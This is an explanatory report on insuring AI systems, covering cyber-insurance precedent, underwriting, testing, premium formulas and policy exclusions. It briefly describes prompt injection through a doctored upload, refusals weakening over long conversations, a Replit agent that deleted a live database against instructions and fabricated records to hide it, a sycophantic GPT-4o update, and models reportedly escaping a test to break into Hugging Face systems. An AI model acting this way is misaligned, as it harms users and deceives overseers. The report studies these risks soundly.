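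Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI because it also covers software that changes constantly and that few underwriters understand. It grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell residents when somebody stole their personal information. People who learned of a theft could sue, and companies wanted cover for the lawsuits. A 2015 survey by the Ponemon Institute put the average cost of these lawsuits at $1.07 million per breached firm, more than the cost of investigating the breach. Insurers later extended the policies to ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them.

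Officials hoped that besides paying claims, insurers would learn from them which safeguards worked, give discounts to companies that used those safeguards, and update the terms every year. This was the idea at a meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012. People now make almost exactly the same case for AI insurance.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers did not improve their customers' security. Insurers sent applicants long questionnaires asking whether they encrypted data or used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes and still have encrypted its data badly or left some old accounts unprotected. Insurers learned so little from the answers that most set premiums by revenue and industry. As a result, a company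 that spent heavily on security paid about the same as a careless competitor of the same size.

Competition on price kept the examinations shallow. Suppose a thorough technical assessment costs $15,000 and the annual premium is $40,000. An insurer that pays for the assessment has to recover the money, so a rival that relies on a questionnaire can charge less and win the customer. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers tended to skip such assessments while the market was growing quickly. They were then unprepared when ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and they had to raise premiums.

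Paying ransoms creates a problem that boilers and fuel tanks never did, because it affects how criminals behave. If rebuilding a company's systems would cost $3 million and the gang wants $1 million, the insurer saves $2 million by reimbursing the ransom. The gang can then attack another company, very likely one covered by a different insurer. Trout compares this with kidnap insurance, where cover can make a person a more attractive target. Kidnap insurers have worked hard to contain the problem, and scholars credit the small number of firms in that market. Cyber insurers have found it harder to coordinate.

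The most damaging part of the record is insurers' failure to learn from claims, which they were expected to do well because they see so many. Fear of lawsuits led their lawyers to keep investigators' findings from the attacked company. The same fear discouraged insurers from gathering details themselves, since a plaintiff might obtain the records. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff see this as an admission that a decade of waiting for insurers to collect the data had failed. They want regulators to require incident reports and tests of AI now.

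The anaesthetists had faced the same legal danger and avoided it by reading only the files of closed claims. They had to wait years for each lesson, which mattered little in anaesthesia because the human airway does not change. But a cyberattack from five years ago may reveal little about the next one.

### The defence of cyber insurers

Trout accepts much of this history but says that insurers have begun to do better. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form, sometimes with the help of the cloud companies that run those systems. They have also agreed to require a few safeguards, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

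It is difficult to tell how much of this was the insurers' doing, because technology companies and regulators were pushing the same safeguard over the same period. An outside scan can find an internet-facing server with a known flaw, but may miss an old internal account that needs only a password.

Trout's other evidence is insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. He gives 40 to 60 per cent as the usual target. In 2017, the year of the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, the ratio for US cyber insurance was only 32.4 per cent. It rose steeply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the Covid-19 pandemic, and later fell. Schwarcz and Wolff date the rise in ransomware claims from 2019, before the pandemic, so Covid is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

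A low loss ratio shows that insurers charged enough, not that their customers were safe. Trout himself says that it reveals little about whether insurers priced individual companies correctly. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, put the United States market at $16.5 billion a year, but an industry can be large and profitable without its customers improving their defences. Neither side has a comparison as good as Michigan's, with similar companies under different insurance arrangements. On the evidence so far, Schwarcz and Wolff are right about the market's first two decades, and the recent improvement is real, although no one has measured it.

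AI insurers could start with what cyber insurers lacked. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' claims about their own security. Trout and colleagues propose that AI insurers set up a shared incident database, agree on how to classify incidents, and require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. They also want the law to require disclosure of severe incidents. Trout points out that disclosure rules helped in cybersecurity because companies that could no longer hide an incident had more reason to prevent the next one.

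AI might also be easier to insure than cyber risk in one respect, since many AI failures are accidents rather than attacks by an enemy who adapts. Schwarcz and Wolff agree in principle but expect the speed of AI development to cancel this advantage, except in narrow uses with a long track record, where a few insurers have guaranteed a system's performance for years. They also expect fewer underwriters to have the chance to become experts in AI, because AI losses fall under many kinds of policy, while cyber cover is now mostly a separate policy with its own specialists.

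### Why some insurers succeeded

Insurers' successes depended on precautions that an outsider could see. A tank's age and material are on record, and an inspector can test a boiler's valve. A company's network security is much harder to observe, and so is a person's driving until the insurer installs a sensor. Even a visible precaution can give a false impression of safety if the test is too narrow, as the unprotected passenger's side of those SUVs showed.

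Finding out which precautions work costs money, and an insurer acting alone has little reason to pay for it. Abraham and Schwarcz point out that once an insurer has made a customer safer, a rival can win that customer by offering a lower premium. Car insurers solved this problem by jointly funding an institute, and malpractice insurers solved it by opening their files to a professional society. Cyber insurers have only recently begun to pool their loss data, through bodies such as CyberAcuView. Trout observes that nearly all the best-known successes involved mutual insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure, so the gains stay among their members. Mutual ownership cannot be essential, though, because Michigan's tank owners bought their cover from ordinary commercial insurers.

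Insurers' knowledge of a risk must also stay accurate long enough to be useful. Steel corrodes at much the same rate every decade, so insurers can use data on old leaks to price the risk of new ones. AI changes much faster. Trout and colleagues use an estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. Harms that take decades to appear cause a different problem. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when premiums could no longer change what their employers had done.

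Finally, insurers must be able to refuse cover, and refusal must have serious consequences for the customer. A Michigan gas station that no insurer would cover could not legally operate, so its owner replaced the tanks or closed. In contrast, for years a company refused cyber insurance because of poor network security could fill in another insurer's questionnaire. Cyber insurers probably gained the power to insist on safeguards only after the ransomware losses, when cover became expensive and insurers were reluctant to take on their rivals' riskiest customers.

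## How an insurer assesses and prices an AI system

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed a process for insuring AI agents, from application to renewal. It requires far more than cyber insurers' questionnaires did. The 37 contributors include staff from the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. Some insurers already carry out parts of the process, but much of it is still a plan.

A hypothetical online lender runs an AI agent that has a million conversations a year with customers. The agent answers questions about loans, reads documents that customers upload and can change repayment dates. The lender wants liability cover in case the agent gives bad advice or reveals someone's records.

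### The application

The insurer starts with the usual questions about revenue, sector and customers, then asks whether the agent deals with the public or only with staff, and whether it recommends actions or carries them out. It also asks how closely people supervise the agent, whether it works with other agents, and how open-ended its tasks are. The lender's answers would worry an underwriter, because customers see the agent's mistakes before any employee does and the agent can act on its own.

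The insurer also needs to know who is responsible for AI risk at the company, what authority that person has and how much they understand. Trout and colleagues think this is probably some of the most useful information an underwriter can gather. The underwriter can check whether the person can explain the "rule of two", which says an agent should have at most two of three permissions: to read material from untrusted sources, to see private data, and to communicate with outsiders or make important changes inside the company. The lender's agent has all three, so a customer could upload a payslip containing hidden instructions and perhaps get the agent to reveal another borrower's records. The lender could reduce the danger by letting the agent see only one customer's records at a time.

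The underwriter should also ask for evidence, such as logs of tests, incidents and near misses, and the rate at which employees overrule the agent. A rate near zero is hard to interpret, because the agent may be excellent or the employees may be approving whatever it proposes.

Some applicants will unknowingly give wrong answers. Their employees may use public AI tools without approval, as Hinton (2026) notes in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. Beinsure's *KYND launches AI detection tool for cyber insurance underwriting* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a tool that identifies AI technologies on companies' websites. The tool might find the lender's chat agent but would probably miss an employee who pastes a customer's file into a public chatbot.

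In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, companies that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious AI incidents tended to be more interested in insurance. An insurer that measures use can charge heavy users more, but applicants have a reason to conceal past incidents, and the insurer can't charge for incidents it doesn't know about.

### Testing the agent

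Questionnaires also go out of date quickly, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to use four kinds of test as well. Benchmarks are standard sets of problems that testers give to many systems under the same conditions. Insurers can use them to compare systems quickly but learn little from them about the lender's own agent, which may run on a high-scoring model and still quote last year's interest rates because nobody updated its files.

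A performance evaluation tests the agent on the work it will do in practice. Testers might ask it thousands of realistic loan questions and count the wrong answers, so the underwriter can estimate how often it fails. In red teaming, testers attack the system, for example with the doctored payslip, to find out how bad a failure could be. The attacks should include long conversations, because a refusal that holds at first often weakens by the tenth message.

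Chaos testing, which engineers at Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered for ordinary software, means breaking part of a system and watching how the rest responds. The testers might make the lender's credit-checking tool return nonsense. The fault costs little if the agent notices and hands the customer to an employee, but if the agent carries on, one broken tool could lead to thousands of bad decisions. In that case the underwriter should allow for large losses from a single cause.

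Tests can reveal differences between AI systems that otherwise seem similar. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability and age. The results differed greatly, apparently in large part because the developers had used different safeguards. But thorough testing requires applicants to give outsiders access to their systems, which takes time and creates security risks, so insurers may have to offer lower premiums in return for deeper access.

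### The premium formula

The test results go into a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − margin)

Severity is the average cost of a claim, probability is the number of claims per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Multiplied together, they give the expected loss. The system factor adjusts this for the agent's design and safeguards. The sector factor adjusts it for the line of business, since bad financial advice usually costs more than an error in a shop's stock list. The accumulation factor raises it to account for the chance that one cause produces claims from many customers at once. The margin is the share of the premium meant for the insurer's profit, but in practice it must also pay for staff and testing, because the formula has no separate term for those costs.

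Suppose the insurer expects two claims per million conversations, at $150,000 each. The lender's million conversations then produce an expected loss of $300,000 a year. Good safeguards earn the lender a system factor of 0.8, its sector factor is 1.5 and the accumulation factor is 1.25. With a margin of 25 per cent, the premium is

$300,000 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.25 ÷ 0.75 = $600,000.

Without good safeguards, the system factor might be 1.4 and the premium $1.05 million. Good safeguards would then save the lender $450,000 a year, so it has reason to spend up to that much on them, much as Michigan's filling stations had reason to replace old tanks. This saving is generous, at 43 per cent of the higher premium. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40 per cent according to engineers'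 safety reports. With a 25 per cent discount, the lender would have reason to spend only about $260,000 a year on safeguards.

An insurer can estimate severity, the size of a loss, from claims that didn't involve AI, because a borrower who follows bad advice loses the same amount whether a person or a program gave it. Until there are enough AI claims, the insurer has to estimate the probability of a loss mainly from performance evaluations. Insurers usually measure exposure by revenue or staff numbers, but actual use is a better measure because it often jumps when a company moves an agent from a pilot into full service.

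An insurer can count the same safeguards twice when it applies the system factor. If the testers evaluated the agent with its filters switched on, the low claim rate already reflects them, and a further discount for filters would make the premium too low. The formula handles accumulation even less well. A factor of 1.25 raises the premium by a quarter, but if a fault in a popular model caused claims from a thousand customers in the same week, the insurer would need far more capital than the extra premium would provide. Trout and colleagues say the uncertainty is greatest for accumulation, and for now insurers mostly manage this risk with exclusions and low limits.

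### Cover that pays when a model misses its target

An insurer can insure a model's performance, which spares it from having to predict lawsuits. Munich Re, which mainly sells insurance to other insurers, has offered such cover since 2018 under the name aiSure. A developer guarantees its customers a certain level of accuracy, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Carrier Management (2022) gives the example of TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric-car batteries for manufacturers such as Audi and Daimler. A manufacturer has good reason to want the estimate guaranteed, because testing a battery by hand means taking it out of the car.

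According to Emerj, Munich Re sets the guarantee by reviewing how the developer built and tested the model, then estimating the probability distribution of its results. Suppose a model's yearly accuracy follows a bell curve with a mean of 96 per cent and a standard deviation of one percentage point. A guarantee of 94 per cent would pay out in about 2 years out of 100. Raising the guarantee to 95 per cent would increase that to about 16 years out of 100.

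Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, now offers up to €15 million of this cover with Munich Re. The Royal Gazette reports that the cover pays when a system misses an accuracy target the developer and its customer agreed in advance. It leaves outages, data breaches and negligent use to ordinary cyber and technology policies, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. Cover can also be based on how a system compares with a person. In a case Munich Re describes, a bank wants AI models to value homes before it lends against them, and the cover pays for losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made.

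Performance cover suits frequent, small errors. If a model values 10,000 homes a year, the insurer soon learns whether its estimate was right. But average accuracy is a poor predictor of rare, severe failures. The lender's agent could answer 99.9 per cent of questions correctly and still give a stranger someone else's bank details. Trout and colleagues expect performance guarantees to make up a shrinking share of AI cover.

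### From monitoring to renewal

After the lender has its policy, the insurer has to keep checking the agent, because the lender may change it or the lender's supplier may change the underlying model. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because the model had begun reinforcing users' delusions. The update could change the risks of businesses that relied on the model, even if they changed nothing themselves.

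Trout and colleagues propose repeating the technical tests about every quarter and the full audit every year. The audit would have two rounds, with time for repairs between them, and customers who did not fix their problems could face a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal. Later, cloud companies and model developers could supply much of the information automatically, including which model a customer uses, whether its filters are on and how often its agent moves money. An insurer could then notice if the lender's agent drifted from repayment dates into investment advice, a risk it had not priced.

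Cyber insurance offers some evidence that this sort of attention helps. The same report cites a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 per cent. However, companies that buy insurance may be better protected to begin with.

Suppose the agent starts telling borrowers they can skip payments without a penalty. Somebody has to stop it before it tells thousands more, so insurers would need engineers on call who can isolate an agent or restore an earlier version. A claims adjuster then compares the agent's logs with the lender's insurance application. If the lender said employees approved every new repayment date and the logs show no approvals, the insurer may refuse to pay.

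The logs should not depend on the agent's own account. A coding agent from Replit, told to make no changes, deleted a live database and then fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the loss. It can also be hard to tell whose software was at fault. Where a policy excludes errors by the underlying model, investigators may have to ask that model the same questions without the lender's software and see whether the error recurs. If hidden instructions on a web page misled the agent, the page may have changed by the time investigators check it.

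At renewal the insurer recalculates the premium. If the lender expects three million conversations next year and nothing else changes, the premium triples to $1.8 million. Lessons from claims can take a year or more to reach the underwriters, so they have to rely mostly on new test results.

### What the loss data show

In 2026 Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organisation, examined the public record of AI incidents and lawsuits. Hinton (2026) reports their main figures in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Misinformation or deepfakes made up 599 of the 713 incidents involving generative AI, and 150 of the 249 lawsuits concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

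These figures help little in pricing the lender's policy. The lender makes no deepfakes and trains no models, and Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that deployers barely appear in the data. Even if all the other 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits involved deployers, an insurer would have too few cases to price cover separately for each sector and type of agent. Public databases also rarely record what an incident cost. The totals depend heavily on what researchers count, since Trout and colleagues cite about 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025 alone.

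Insurers' own files should be more useful, but they record many AI losses under other categories. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, according to Allianz, yet it is not among the top 20 categories in claims data. Hinton reports Allianz's explanation that many AI losses are classed as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and that most insurers cannot yet track them. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla have proposed treating AI as its own class of risk. This would help to separate AI losses from others.

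The trends are hard to interpret too. AIUC estimates that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. The data are too noisy to support strong conclusions, and the largest claims seem to be growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. By 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company, was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, which it blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If claims per unit of use fall by 80 per cent but the average claim becomes ten times as large, an insurer's expected losses per unit of use double.

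The mix of incidents also changes. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection, reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, according to TIME.

### A shared incident database

Trout and colleagues propose a shared incident database that would combine insurers' claims with public reports. Each entry would record the type of system, the model it used, the harm, the estimated loss and the cause, with logs attached where possible. American law already allows insurers to pool claims data, so the main obstacle is competition. An insurer with better data can set better prices than its rivals, which gives it a reason not to share its data.

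They answer that AI data go out of date so quickly that an insurer gains little by hoarding them. Their short useful life also makes the data less valuable to everyone else, but pooling still helps because it collects cases faster. Twenty insurers with five claims each would learn little alone, but a hundred claims pooled in the same year might reveal a pattern while it was still relevant.

AI companies would also have to report incidents that never became claims. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could run something similar for AI. Few companies will volunteer a near miss that could damage their reputation, so the proposal would require them to disclose severe incidents. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to report some incidents, but much of the information will go only to regulators. Companies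 also can't report failures that nobody notices, and an agent can keep giving plausible wrong answers for a long time.

### Test scores in place of a claims history

Even a complete database would cover only past events. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will increase eightfold over a one-year policy. An insurer can learn little about an agent that can issue refunds from claims involving a chatbot that misstated a refund policy.

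Insurers prefer past claims to any other evidence. Flo and Rudolf, two entrepreneurs who spent a month exploring an AI insurance business, called claims histories the industry's "gold standard" and proposed borrowing one for AI. If assessors found that an AI lawyer made mistakes at the same rate as human lawyers, an insurer could price it from human lawyers' malpractice claims. They found no reinsurer willing to work with them and dropped the project. They also warned that the size of a loss depends almost entirely on the legal case rather than on the AI. Pricing from human claims is also difficult because copies of one AI system might all make the same mistake at once, which human lawyers rarely do.

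A few thousand tests alone cannot establish a failure rate as low as two per million. After n tests without a failure, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. ElevenLabs' voice agents went through 5,835 tests. Even if that many randomly chosen conversations produced no failures, they would show only that the rate was below about 500 per million. Showing that it was below two per million would take 1.5 million conversations without a failure.

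Most errors never lead to a claim, so testers can estimate the error rate from tens of thousands of conversations, far fewer than they would need to estimate the claim rate. But the insurer can learn only from actual claims how many customers will notice an error, lose money by it and sue. Suppose, for example, that testers find an error in one of every 1,000 of the lender's conversations. If one error in 500 leads to a claim, the insurer can expect two claims per million conversations, and the premium should be $600,000. If one in 50 does, it can expect 20 claims, and the premium should be $6 million.

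Insurers have sometimes judged a new risk well with little data. In the early decades of nuclear power, they estimated one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. Trout and colleagues report that this was about the right order of magnitude, unlike a government estimate of one per 20,000 years. But reactors change slowly, and engineers could inspect the same one year after year.

Test scores are more reliable for comparing applicants. If one lender's agent makes a fifth as many errors as another's in similar work, its premium should be lower, even if the insurer has misjudged how many errors lead to claims. American property insurers similarly give discounts in towns with high fire-protection scores, though they can check those scores against a long record of fires. AI insurers also have to keep changing their tests, or developers may improve only what the tests cover, as carmakers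 did when they strengthened only the driver's side. With these precautions, an insurer can reward good safeguards before it knows the right overall price, but promising any one customer hundreds of millions of dollars would be rash.

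## Which AI risks insurers cover and which they exclude

Insurers never priced most of the AI cover that businesses now have. An ordinary liability policy usually doesn't distinguish between a person's mistake and a program's. Unless an exclusion applies, the policy covers AI losses without mentioning them, which insurers call silent cover. According to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, a crash involving a self-driving car would often fall under general or product liability insurance, discrimination by a hiring tool under employment practices insurance, and misuse of biometric data under cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent cover.

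Silent cover, where a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, doesn't encourage companies to be careful with it, because an insurer that never asks about AI charges a shop the same premium whether or not its chatbot has been well tested. Customers can't rely on silent cover either, because nobody knows whether an old policy covers a new kind of harm until a court decides. CSIS notes that in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

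An insurer can end the uncertainty by explicitly covering AI losses for a premium, known as affirmative cover, or by excluding them. So far, exclusions have spread much faster than affirmative cover.

### The standard forms and Berkley's wording

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, publishes standard wording that underlies about 82 per cent of US property and casualty policies, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to add any of three ISO exclusions for generative AI, which the forms define as machine-learning systems that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a stricter exclusion. The table draws on Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from an association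 of insurance agents.

| Exclusion | Policies it is for | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
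| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI of any kind |

Personal and advertising injury includes wrongs such as libel and copying someone else's work in an advertisement. The CG 40 48 exclusion could therefore apply if a chatbot defames a customer's rival, but not if it gives dangerous advice about a ladder.

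Suppose a building firm uses a chatbot to help draw a steel staircase, and one of its engineers checks and approves the drawing. The staircase collapses, and an injured visitor sues for $3 million. If the firm's general liability policy includes the CG 40 47 endorsement, the insurer can argue that the injury arose out of generative AI and refuse to pay. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that staff approval may make no difference. If the policy has CG 40 48 instead, the firm keeps its cover, because that endorsement excludes advertising injury but not bodily injury.

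Suppose an employee drew the staircase by hand, but the visitor's lawyer alleges that a chatbot did it. Under CG 40 47, the insurer should have to pay once the facts come out. Berkley's wording would let the insurer refuse because of the allegation alone. Berkley wrote its exclusion for other kinds of policy, so it would matter if, for example, the building's owner sued the firm for professional negligence. A sensible plaintiff's lawyer would try to leave AI out of the complaint, since the firm's insurance may be the only money available to pay the plaintiff.

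If the error came from a program that only predicts how much weight a staircase can bear, ISO's forms might not apply, although an insurer could call the prediction a "response". Berkley's definition of AI, by contrast, expressly includes systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions.

An exclusion for losses that "arise out of" AI leaves open how closely AI must be connected to the loss. American courts generally read exclusions narrowly and in the customer's favour, as Jones Day points out. But by July 2026 no leading case had settled what the AI exclusions mean, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Some insurers use even looser wording. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the customer's actual or alleged use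 of generative AI, which might apply if someone had used a chatbot to write an email arranging a site visit.

Customers can ask the insurer to drop the exclusion, define "use" precisely or make an exception for incidental use. A large company with a good broker has a fair chance of success, but a small building firm will probably have to accept the wording it receives and may not notice the change.

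### Filings, approvals and actual use

American insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. The Information reported that regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

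Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports a much lower approval rate, using data from Insuraviews, a company that tracks such filings. In the data for January to 21 April 2026, regulators had approved just over 41 per cent of generative AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1 per cent. The approval rates in the two sources probably differ because many filings in the Insuraviews data were still awaiting a decision. Both sources show that regulators rarely object. In some states a form counts as approved if the regulator doesn't reject it by a deadline, so approval may not mean that anyone examined it closely. Regulators' objections included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI.

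Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports a later count by Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to building contractors. The company found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force, and only Minnesota had none. One national insurer can file the same form in dozens of states, and a filing allows an insurer to use the wording without putting it on anyone's policy, so these figures don't measure how many insurers or policies exclude generative AI.

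AIG told regulators that claims over generative AI would probably increase, but it has also said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Insurers often file an exclusion to keep the option open, then apply it only to customers they consider risky. Competition discourages wider use, because a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to a business that uses AI every day. Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's exclusion forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells cover for the AI losses these forms exclude, had predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but nobody has published evidence that he was right.

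An insurer can influence a customer by offering to leave an exclusion out of the policy in return for better safeguards. Insuraviews expects some exclusions to be blanket and others to preserve cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an auditor can check. Unlike silent cover, the second kind would reward disclosure and record-keeping.

In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting more exclusions, for AI agents. Less than two weeks later OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even without an exclusion, existing policies might not cover a company whose own agent did something similar. According to CSIS, security chiefs are being advised to check how their cyber and technology policies define "user", because a policy that limits the term to employees and contractors may not apply to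 a rogue agent's actions.

### Berliner's test of insurability

Insurers' caution has a basis in nine criteria that Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re set out in 1982 for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2026) applied these criteria to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurers look for | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
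| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can afford | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services |
| Average loss | Claims of a manageable size | Misinformation and fines can be very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate how often they happen | Data are scarce, though there should be enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to check AI systems and how businesses manage them |
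| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer them |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

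The Association judged that generative AI failed three criteria for insurability: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. It found some difficulty with five other criteria and little with one. It rated older kinds of AI, which do narrow jobs such as sorting or predicting, as fairly insurable. The Association calls these ratings "inherently subjective" and offers them as a basis for discussion.

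The failure on average loss is the least convincing of the three. CSIS illustrates it with losses that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to $1.5 billion, for a copyright settlement by Anthropic. Another example is the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who used deepfakes of its executives. These cases have little in common except AI, and no insurer would have to cover them under one policy at one price. An insurer that covered only chatbots' mistakes about refunds would probably face mostly small claims.

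Information asymmetry is a more serious problem, but insurers can reduce it. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants and found that most of their answers rested on opinion rather than data. Insurers collected little information about how customers used AI. The tests and monitoring that Trout and colleagues propose would provide much of this information. But testing individual customers can't make the worst case affordable for insurers if thousands of businesses rely on the same faulty model.

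The Association also reproduced an analysis, based on earlier work by the broker Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, CSIS counts 13 in which cover is available, 9 in which it is limited and 90 in which policies exclude it. The 90 exclusions overstate the gap in cover, because a business needs only one of its policies to pay. Some would also apply without AI, since employment insurance, for example, is not expected to cover a patent dispute. Claims for bodily injury from a faulty AI product remain insurable under general and product liability policies unless an insurer adds CG 40 47 or CG 35 08. The few AI risks that none of the eight kinds of insurance covers are more worrying.

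Demand doesn't seem to be the obstacle. The Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries. Eling, Jia and Wang report in *Insights* that more than 90 per cent wanted cover for generative AI, and two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums. But the respondents weren't committing to buy anything, and an extra 10 per cent on a $60,000 premium is only $6,000, which may not buy much cover from an insurer that can't estimate the losses.

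### Cover that names AI

Businesses can already buy several kinds of affirmative cover. AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer. Armilla, which sells on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million for poor performance, hallucinations and breaches of regulations. Munich Re and Mosaic offer performance cover with a €15 million limit. In June 2026 the insurer CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its existing types of policy. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million for separate AI policies, with yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

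Testudo, which began selling in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI output, including claims of financial loss, defamation, copyright infringement and injury. It insures businesses that use other companies' AI, but not those that develop or modify models. In 2024, AXA XL added coverage to its cyber policies for companies' own generative AI projects, but this may not protect a business that just uses ChatGPT. A company that customises someone else's model could find that neither product suits it.

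Some policies mention AI but provide very little cover. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act only up to 2.5 per cent of the policy limit. A customer with a €10 million policy would receive at most €250,000 towards a fine, while the largest fines can exceed €35 million. Chubb covers certain AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers at once.

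Small firms have fewer options. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Munich Re's subsidiary HSB introduced AI liability cover for them in March 2026. But Trades Coverage found no separate product from state-licensed insurers that would restore the cover building contractors lose through the exclusions.

These insurers differ greatly in what they require. Every quarter, AIUC has outside testers repeat the evaluations behind its certificate. Before its launch, Testudo promised customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits". Both would count as growth in the AI insurance market, but Testudo's approach resembles that of the early cyber insurers.

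### The laboratories' own cover

The companies that build the most powerful models have the largest gap between what they might owe and what they can insure. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. That is 1.5 per cent of the $20 billion that Trout estimates is the most cover any company could assemble. It is far too little to give a laboratory a reason to take an expensive precaution.

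In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of pirating about half a million books. Its insurance did not pay the whole amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurers might treat an accident differently, because liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and the alleged piracy was deliberate. Better evidence comes from the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, in which it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity.

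OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captive insurers, which are subsidiaries that a company funds to insure its own risks. If a laboratory put $500 million into a captive and the captive bought $200 million of cover from outside insurers, only that $200 million would be other people's money. A captive can keep funds ready for claims, but any pressure for safety has to come from the outside insurers, because the laboratory won't learn much from inspecting itself.

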